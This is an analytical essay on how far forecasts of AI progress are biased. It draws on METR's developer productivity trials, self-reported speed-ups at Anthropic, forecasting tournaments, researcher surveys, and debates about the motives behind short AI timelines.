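In September 2026, several insiders gave high odds of extinction. Prediction Market Prof (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All*, called those odds "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning claims that people make without caring whether they are true. He guessed that the companies were about to cut their investment. Anthropic's filing two months later gave little sign of a cut, with nearly $900 billion of commitments for computing power, but one company's contracts don't show what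 the others intend.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in the one Meta published when it went public. But much of the section covers ordinary matters such as competition and regulation. Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can, since shareholders are more likely to sue over a risk the company didn't disclose. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of what a company believes than a hopeful claim in the same document.

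Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, thought Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger, since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. If he is right, the company's lawyers and bankers apparently did not expect talk of extinction to attract shareholders. That is evidence against the idea that the company's warnings are mainly aimed at investors, although they might still appeal to regulators or researchers it wants to hire.

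Amodei has also made a testable prediction of harm. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. According to Todd, AI had not had a large effect on employment by October 2026. The forecast has not failed, because Amodei said "could" and the period he gave runs until 2030. Even a correct forecast would not show whether he meant it as a warning or a sales pitch, since Anthropic will probably have sold a great deal of software if unemployment rises that far.

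## Estimates of how much AI speeds up software work

AI company leaders' forecasts depend partly on how much faster their engineers say they work with AI. These engineers use the tools every day, but their estimates may still be wrong. In 2025, METR timed a group of experienced programmers and found that AI had slowed them down, although they believed it had sped them up.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks,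 which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and versions of Claude that were among the best models of early 2025.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The measurement is rough because there were so few developers. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. But even if the true figure was only 2%, the developers' belief was off by 22 percentage points.

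The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6, both with and without AI. Their optimism about AI may have caused some of the slowdown, because they were free to work without it and could have done so if they had noticed it was slowing them down.

Models have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers now. The trial is still useful because the same people made forecasts, did the work and judged the results, while the researchers measured what happened.

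### What outside experts predicted

Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. Both groups were further off than the developers. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut task times by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, while the economists were mostly academics and doctoral students with no obvious stake in the tools. Yet the economists did not predict a smaller speed-up than the experts did, which they should have done if a stake in AI were the main cause of the error. Desire therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The economists may have relied on earlier experiments, in which developers had worked 21% and 56% faster with AI on artificial tasks.

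This doesn't rule out desirability bias among the developers. The experts were predicting other people's results, while the developers had just done the work themselves, so the two groups could have made similar errors for different reasons. The economists may also have hoped that AI would do well.

### Why AI can feel faster than it is

Using AI may feel faster because it takes less effort. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. One said the work "felt like less effort". After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they got something from it besides speed. But another developer noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues were unsure whether developers were trading speed for ease.

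Developers also had to compare the time they spent on a task with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI, because they did each task only once. Large time savings may be easier to remember than small delays. One developer thought AI had saved three hours on a kind of task they had never done before. The delays were more scattered. Developers rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

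AI also changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. To see how the two can differ, suppose an academic spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Her average speed-up for the week is

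(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9

Someone who uses AI to build a website can truthfully report that she worked 3.9 times as fast. But if she would never have built the website by hand, the value of her work may have risen only slightly.

A developer can save time with AI by sending colleagues code that takes them longer to check. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than their output.

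### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

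Becker and colleagues considered these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Those who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

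Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose AI would cut the time by 10% on seven of a developer's tasks and by 60% on three others of the same length. If she submitted only the first seven, the measured saving would be 10%, but the average across all ten would be 25%.

Becker and colleagues therefore think the true speed-up was probably larger than they measured. They are likely right, but they assume that developers gain most from AI on the tasks where they expect it to help most. In the first trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI would help overall. A developer may also refuse to work without AI because the work is tedious, even if AI saves little time.

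METR (2026) also tried an easier method that did not require anyone to work without AI. A researcher there collected 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff did in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The estimates cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI, some of which may not have been worth doing by hand.

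### What AI company employees report

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic said it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said that figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

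Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated, with low confidence, a speed-up of only about 1.55 times. This means the AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its employees work 1.55 times as fast without AI. The estimate covers meetings and thinking as well as programming, which may explain part of the difference from the poll.

The table converts changes in task time to speeds, where 1 means no change.

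| People and period | What the estimate covers | Source of the estimate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | Speed on trial tasks | Their own belief afterwards | 1.25 |
| The same developers | Speed on trial tasks | Measurement | 0.84 |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | Speed on trial tasks | Measurement, probably too low | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | Speed on trial tasks | Measurement, probably too low | 1.04 |
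| 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Speed | Their own belief | 3 |
| The same workers | Value of their work | Their own belief | 1.4 to 2 |
| 130 Anthropic employees, March 2026 | Output | Their own belief | 4 |
| Anthropic employees, spring 2026 | Speed across all their work | Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 |

Anthropic's employees have a much more obvious stake in AI than most of the people in METR's survey, but their median answer was only a third higher. They also had access to a stronger model, which could account for the difference. The comparison is loose, since the two surveys used different questions and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Still, it is little evidence that working for an AI company greatly inflates these estimates.

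METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their answers because of it. If so, knowing about a past error can reduce overestimates, though METR also considered that its staff may have overcorrected.

### An independent check inside Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined set of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams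 Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's models improved, which is different from how fast its employees worked. Redwood Research had suggested a rough way to relate the two:

progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

Here L is how many times faster the employees work. The formula assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better methods and one-third from larger training runs. The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so methods improve less than L times as fast. If L is 4, overall progress is only about 1.75 times as fast.

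If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone raised the rate of progress to about 1.7. On Redwood's formula, employees would have to work about 3.8 times as fast to produce that increase, which is close to the median answer in Anthropic's poll. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, they would have to work about twice as fast. The result also depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood thought values from 0.3 to 0.7 were somewhat plausible, and with the higher METR figure these imply that employees worked about 3 to 11 times as fast.

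METR's assessment therefore makes the employees' estimate harder to dismiss as wishful thinking, but does not confirm it. Anthropic's models also improved between March and October, so an estimate that was too high in March could have been about right by October.

Some outsiders had expected too little acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial increase, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The 2025 trial gave people good reason to distrust self-reports, but they may have discounted those reports too heavily.

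Anthropic's public statements were also more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in an August report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. If Anthropic were exaggerating to impress investors, we would expect its public estimate to be higher than its private one. However, Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of AI progress as a warning threshold in its safety assessments, so it had a reason to prefer a figure below 2.

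Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

### How a trial could isolate motive

None of these studies varied how much people wanted AI to help. To isolate the effect of that desire on estimates, researchers would have to randomly assign people a stake in the result, as Mayraz did with wheat prices, without changing how they work. If developers earned a bonus for being faster with AI, for example, they might try harder on those tasks.

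Researchers could avoid this by introducing the stake after the work was finished. They would promise some developers a bonus if a separate group was faster with AI, and promise other developers the same bonus if that group was slower. The developers promised bonuses would then estimate their own speed-up and earn a reward for accuracy. Any consistent difference in errors between those promised a bonus for a faster result and those promised one for a slower result would be due to the stake.

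Such a study would need many more people than METR's first trial. If developers' errors typically varied by about 20 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 250 for a 5-point difference. They would also have to keep people who dislike working without AI from dropping out. Becker and colleagues suggest shorter experiments, higher pay or giving everyone fixed tasks, though these tasks would be less like the developers' normal work.

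To test whether reduced effort makes AI feel faster, researchers could show recordings of the work to other programmers and ask them to estimate the time saved. These observers would not have felt the effort, so if they overestimated the savings just as much, reduced effort would probably not be the main cause of the overestimate.

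## Enthusiasts, experts and neutral forecasters compared on AI progress

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that a selection effect probably makes AGI researchers' forecasts too early by "decades". But since 2022 most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, with company leaders the main exception. Superforecasters, who earned their records mostly on geopolitics and usually have no stake in AI, at first underestimated it more than the experts did.

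### How large the selection effect could be

AI Impacts examined the MIRI collection of public predictions and found that the median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher in other areas. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field, possibly by several decades. However, the groups are small. Of the statements made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else.

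Honest people could produce gaps like these. Suppose that everyone who knows the subject well makes a sincere guess at the date, and that the guesses form a bell curve with a standard deviation (σ) of 20 years. If only the half with the earlier dates join the field, their average will be earlier than the average for all informed people by

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 20 × 0.8 = 16 years

If only the tenth of people who expect the earliest dates join, the difference is 35 years. Both figures assume that people choose their field entirely by the date they expect, but they also care about pay and what they are good at. If the correlation between the date a person expects and their inclination to join is 0.5, the 16-year difference shrinks to 8 years.

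By the same arithmetic, people who stay out give dates that are too late on average, so the gap between the two groups overstates the joiners' error. If half join, each group is off by 16 years and the gap is 32. If a tenth join, the joiners are off by 35 years and everyone else by 4. AGI researchers are a small minority of AI researchers, so AI Impacts attributes most of the two-decade gap to the AGI researchers' error. It says selection could explain roughly the whole gap at most, since wishful thinking or the planning fallacy may also have contributed.

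AGI researchers may also give earlier dates because they know more, and AI Impacts concedes that this is hard to rule out. If so, adding two decades to their forecasts discards some of what they know.

The calculation also compares the joiners with the average informed person, who may be wrong too. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2040, the average informed person expects it in 2065, and people in the field expect it in 2049. Selection has made the field's forecast 16 years earlier, but it is still nine years too late. A listener who adds two decades to the field's forecast will expect 2069, which is 29 years too late.

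Nobody can yet score forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but forecasters have also made many shorter-term predictions about AI, and some of those can now be scored.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

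The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four questions about AI. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
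| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, but the experts had given each one two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The same general improvement in AI models raised all four scores, so the four questions were far from independent. Treating them as independent and multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but their real advantage is probably much closer to what a single question would show.

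Over all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters had, and there their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

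Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which is roughly what we would expect if people join a field because they are optimistic about it. Whether this made them more accurate depended on the technology. The same was true of Greenpeace's forecasters, who were optimistic about both solar panels and tidal power.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple formulas that predicted no change or continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend formula. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

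Participants' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much risk they saw from AI or anything else by 2100, so it didn't show whose long-term views to trust, which the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. The next group of questions will be scored in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

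### A panel that keeps updating

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. It regularly surveys the same people about AI to track how their views change. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. Members of the public also answer the questions.

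Results overtook several of the panel's forecasts within months. The forecasts and results below come from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, and from two Forecasting Research Institute reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The time horizon is METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, here with 80% success.

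| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; median superforecaster: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026, before the survey had closed |
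| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader commenting on the institute's report pointed out. A score of 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. But the experts' forecast was still too low, whether the score was 33% or the 53% that Todd gives for the end of 2025.

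Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he was unsure whether that would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate how scores rise on these tests. The same amount of progress that takes a model from 2% to 4% may later take it from 10% to 20%, but he had implicitly expected something more like 10% to 12%. A forecaster with no stake in how fast AI improves could easily make both mistakes.

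Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. The panel twice rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

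The superforecasters raised their ratings towards the experts'. If the experts' higher ratings had been mostly enthusiasm, we might have expected new evidence to lower them instead. The superforecasters may have been responding to the benchmark results, but general excitement about AI may also have influenced them, and opinions about 2040 can't be checked yet.

By spring 2026, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts on some questions. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. For AGI, superforecasters gave 2047 and experts 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on almost all non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

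The AGI dates are harder to interpret than they look because panelists were asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 might give a later year because she thinks the others will be slow to accept it. Questions of this kind have confused people before. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising its description of an earlier result after a critic pointed out that it did not match what the panelists had been asked to predict.

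The more hopeful a group was about AI, the earlier its date for the eight-hour tasks. Among superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. But three averages are very weak evidence, and superforecasters also became more optimistic about AI's abilities while its test scores were rising quickly.

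### Forecasters who expect AI soon and fear it

Another survey mostly reached people who expect advanced AI soon and fear it. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters through its newsletter and social media around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

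If desirability bias were the main reason for early dates, people this worried should have given later ones. They may still have been biased by something else, such as loyalty to a group in which short timelines are normal. The way AI Digest found them also makes a selection effect almost certain, since people who think AI will change little are unlikely to subscribe to a newsletter about AI progress.

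They were nonetheless quite accurate about tests of AI models. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%, although OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 24%. In August 2025, more than half a year later, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026 and was still more optimistic than most of the panel.

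| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
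| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

On the five tests of AI models, the group's forecasts were too high once, too low twice and almost exactly right twice. Adding a delay to all its forecasts would have made most of them worse. The group also expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned, and even people who thought AI might transform the world within five years guessed too low.

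But within this group, the people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. They forecast higher benchmark scores and did slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be chance.

Accurate forecasts of test scores also give only limited support to early dates for AGI, because people disagree about what the tests measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the short-timeline scenario AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Their disagreement is largely about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards human-level AI. Someone who thinks the tests omit most of what makes work difficult can predict every score correctly and still expect AGI in 2060.

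### The researchers' survey and the Riemann hypothesis

AI Impacts also runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports answers received in 2024 from 1,580 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The question gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

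In November 2026, less than two years after the survey, AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis (VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026)). The researchers had forecast that this would take about 30 years, so the formula used for Simon's chess forecast gives an overrun of about −93%.

VentureBeat notes that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies, so a strict reader could say AI has not yet met the survey's criterion. But even if AI doesn't solve such a problem without any guidance until 2030, the survey's median forecast will have been 24 years too late.

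The previous survey had given a similar answer, so a further year of progress had not brought the estimated date closer. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists the 2023 estimate for a Millennium Prize problem as 27 years, or about 2050.

AI Impacts argues that AI researchers are more optimistic about AI than equally informed people outside the field. In 2024, a listener who corrected for this by adding two decades to the researchers' forecast would have expected AI to solve a famous problem in the 2070s. Whatever effect selection into the field had on the researchers' forecasts, something else had a much larger effect on this one, pushing it toward a later date.

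The panel's experts did somewhat better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), their median forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040, that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, even though he expected AGI soon. The proof alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, but it is more worrying because other results also came sooner than the panel expected.

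The same surveys ask about human-level AI, and the answers have changed quickly of late. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 the date was 2060, and it had moved by only one year since 2016.

However, the answers depend heavily on the wording. Some researchers estimated the probability that human-level AI would exist by a given year, while others estimated the year by which that probability would reach a given level. The first group's answers implied a wait of 34 years and the second group's implied 17, even though the researchers had been assigned at random. That difference is almost as large as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI collection, which contains statements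 in many different forms. Anyone who uses gaps like that to decide how much to discount a forecast may be correcting for wording as much as for optimism.

Few of those invited take part in these surveys. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. To avoid over-representing people with strong views, the organisers pay respondents and describe the survey in the invitation only as being about the future of AI progress. These measures help reduce bias in who answers, but not in who becomes an AI researcher.

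AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, compared the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened six years later and judged them "just right" overall. For 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, researchers' predicted dates had moved later by the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The large underestimates come mostly from the years since, when AI improved unusually quickly. Forecasters who have adjusted to that pace could be too early if it slows.

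In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They also warned that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure anyone's calibration. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because survey respondents follow the models and markets.

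### Where the slower forecasters did well

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The AI company employees worked for developers of the most advanced models, so they had the clearest financial stake in AI.

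The median forecast for annual growth in the American economy was 2.5% in all five groups. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium term. All the groups expected substantial progress in AI by 2030. They expected only small declines in the share of people working or looking for work, about as large as an ageing population would cause anyway.

AI company employees and economists had the same median forecast for economic growth. That is some evidence against a large bias from selection or a financial stake, which should have made the employees expect faster growth, but both groups could have looked up the official forecast and adjusted it slightly. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them, so knowing that someone works for an AI company would help fairly little in predicting their forecast.

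Their expectations were also much milder than Amodei's warning about unemployment. Anyone who took that warning as the general view of AI company employees would probably have been misled.

The cautious forecasts have held up so far. Todd found no large effect on growth or employment by October 2026. He had expected this, writing in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". The result does little to show that forecasters who expect slow progress are more accurate than enthusiasts, since most people in both groups predicted it.

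AI may be affecting particular groups of workers. Karger and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with no more than a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. Some of the panel's forecasters blamed AI and others blamed the wider economy.

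The AI Digest group's forecast of public concern is a clearer case of enthusiasts expecting too much. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some gave figures above 5% because they expected job losses to alarm people. Economists often accuse technologists of overrating the importance of their own technology, and Epoch AI's reviewer thought this looked like the same mistake.

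Economists could be right about growth even if they have underestimated AI. Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists still expected growth of only 3.5% a year, because they think businesses will be slow to adopt new technology and will run into other bottlenecks. Experts disagreed mostly about these economic effects, and much less about how fast AI will improve. The benchmark results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore do little to settle the disagreement.

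## What alignment researchers stand to gain or lose from their own forecasts

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Many of them think superhuman AI could cure most diseases if this work succeeds and kill everyone if it fails. They can both want and fear advanced AI, so it is hard to guess which way their feelings would shift their forecasts.

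Much of the hope comes from transhumanism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his 2014 book on superintelligence brought the danger to a wide audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2000 because he wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that such an AI would probably be dangerous, and the institute turned to making it safe.

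The wish to escape death may matter less here than in Maes's survey. A participant in an online debate about timelines could think of nobody who wanted AGI quickly because they were dying. This participant said that people who feared death mostly became interested in cryonics, the practice of freezing the body in the hope that future doctors can revive it. Expecting to be frozen would give them less reason to want AGI soon.

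### Motives in both directions

Short timelines and a high risk of disaster make alignment research look urgent. A donor has more reason to fund it if AI might kill people in five years than in fifty, and people who warned early will gain status if they turn out to be right. Forecasts can attract attention before anyone knows whether they are right. AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives that year, drew almost a million visitors to its website within weeks. A scenario set in 2045 would probably have drawn fewer. Short timelines can also give people an excuse to avoid difficult long-term projects, as one researcher noticed in himself.

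Long timelines and low risk are more comfortable to believe in. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 can plan for children and a pension. Before ChatGPT, long timelines were also more respectable, since many academics associated short ones with hype. Employers may also prefer that researchers keep their forecasts private. OpenAI hired Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, after he published a detailed forecast of the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that he was less free to speculate in public while he worked there, and that a promised sequel never appeared. These limits on what he could publish did not necessarily change his beliefs.

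Many alignment researchers at AI companies own shares in their employer. The shares gain value if powerful AI arrives soon and sells well, but they are worthless if it kills everyone. These researchers therefore have an incentive to believe that powerful AI will come soon and be safe, whereas researchers at nonprofits have more incentive to believe that it will come soon and be dangerous. If money were the main influence on their forecasts, the two groups should predict similar dates but different levels of risk.

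Some people have acted against their financial interest. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't help much in judging whether his forecast dates are right.

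A researcher can act as if AGI will arrive soon without believing it will. If it does arrive soon, few people will have had time to work on alignment, so each extra year of work matters more. Someone who puts only a 20% chance on AGI within ten years might reasonably devote most of her effort to that case. Colleagues who judge her beliefs by her projects would think she expects AGI sooner than she does.

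### "The AI Timelines Scam" and the replies

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam" that social and financial pressures were making the predicted dates for AGI too early. Despite the title, she thought people were mostly deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying.

Her argument is strongest as a claim about which evidence reaches the public. People who promise quick results attract more money. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project won more than a billion euros from the European Union, though by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. People also give money because they fear a rival. After Japan announced an ambitious AI programme in 1982, some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win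 government funding.

Critics, meanwhile, face social pressure. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, AI researchers at his own university avoided having lunch with him in public. Decades later, researchers responded to Gary Marcus's criticism of deep learning by telling him to propose an alternative, or to raise his objections at scientific conferences instead of in magazines. Some AI safety researchers also kept their reasons for short timelines secret, saying that publishing them might help someone build AGI. An outsider who reads only the published technical arguments could therefore see a biased sample, even if every author is honest.

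Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped write AI 2027, replied that someone could write an equally convincing essay about biases towards long timelines. His point follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds after the examples = odds before × P(finding such examples | a bias towards early dates) / P(finding such examples | no such bias)

If a motivated writer could find these examples either way, the two probabilities are equal and the examples should not change the odds. Alexander also pointed out that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, so business incentives did not explain their views.

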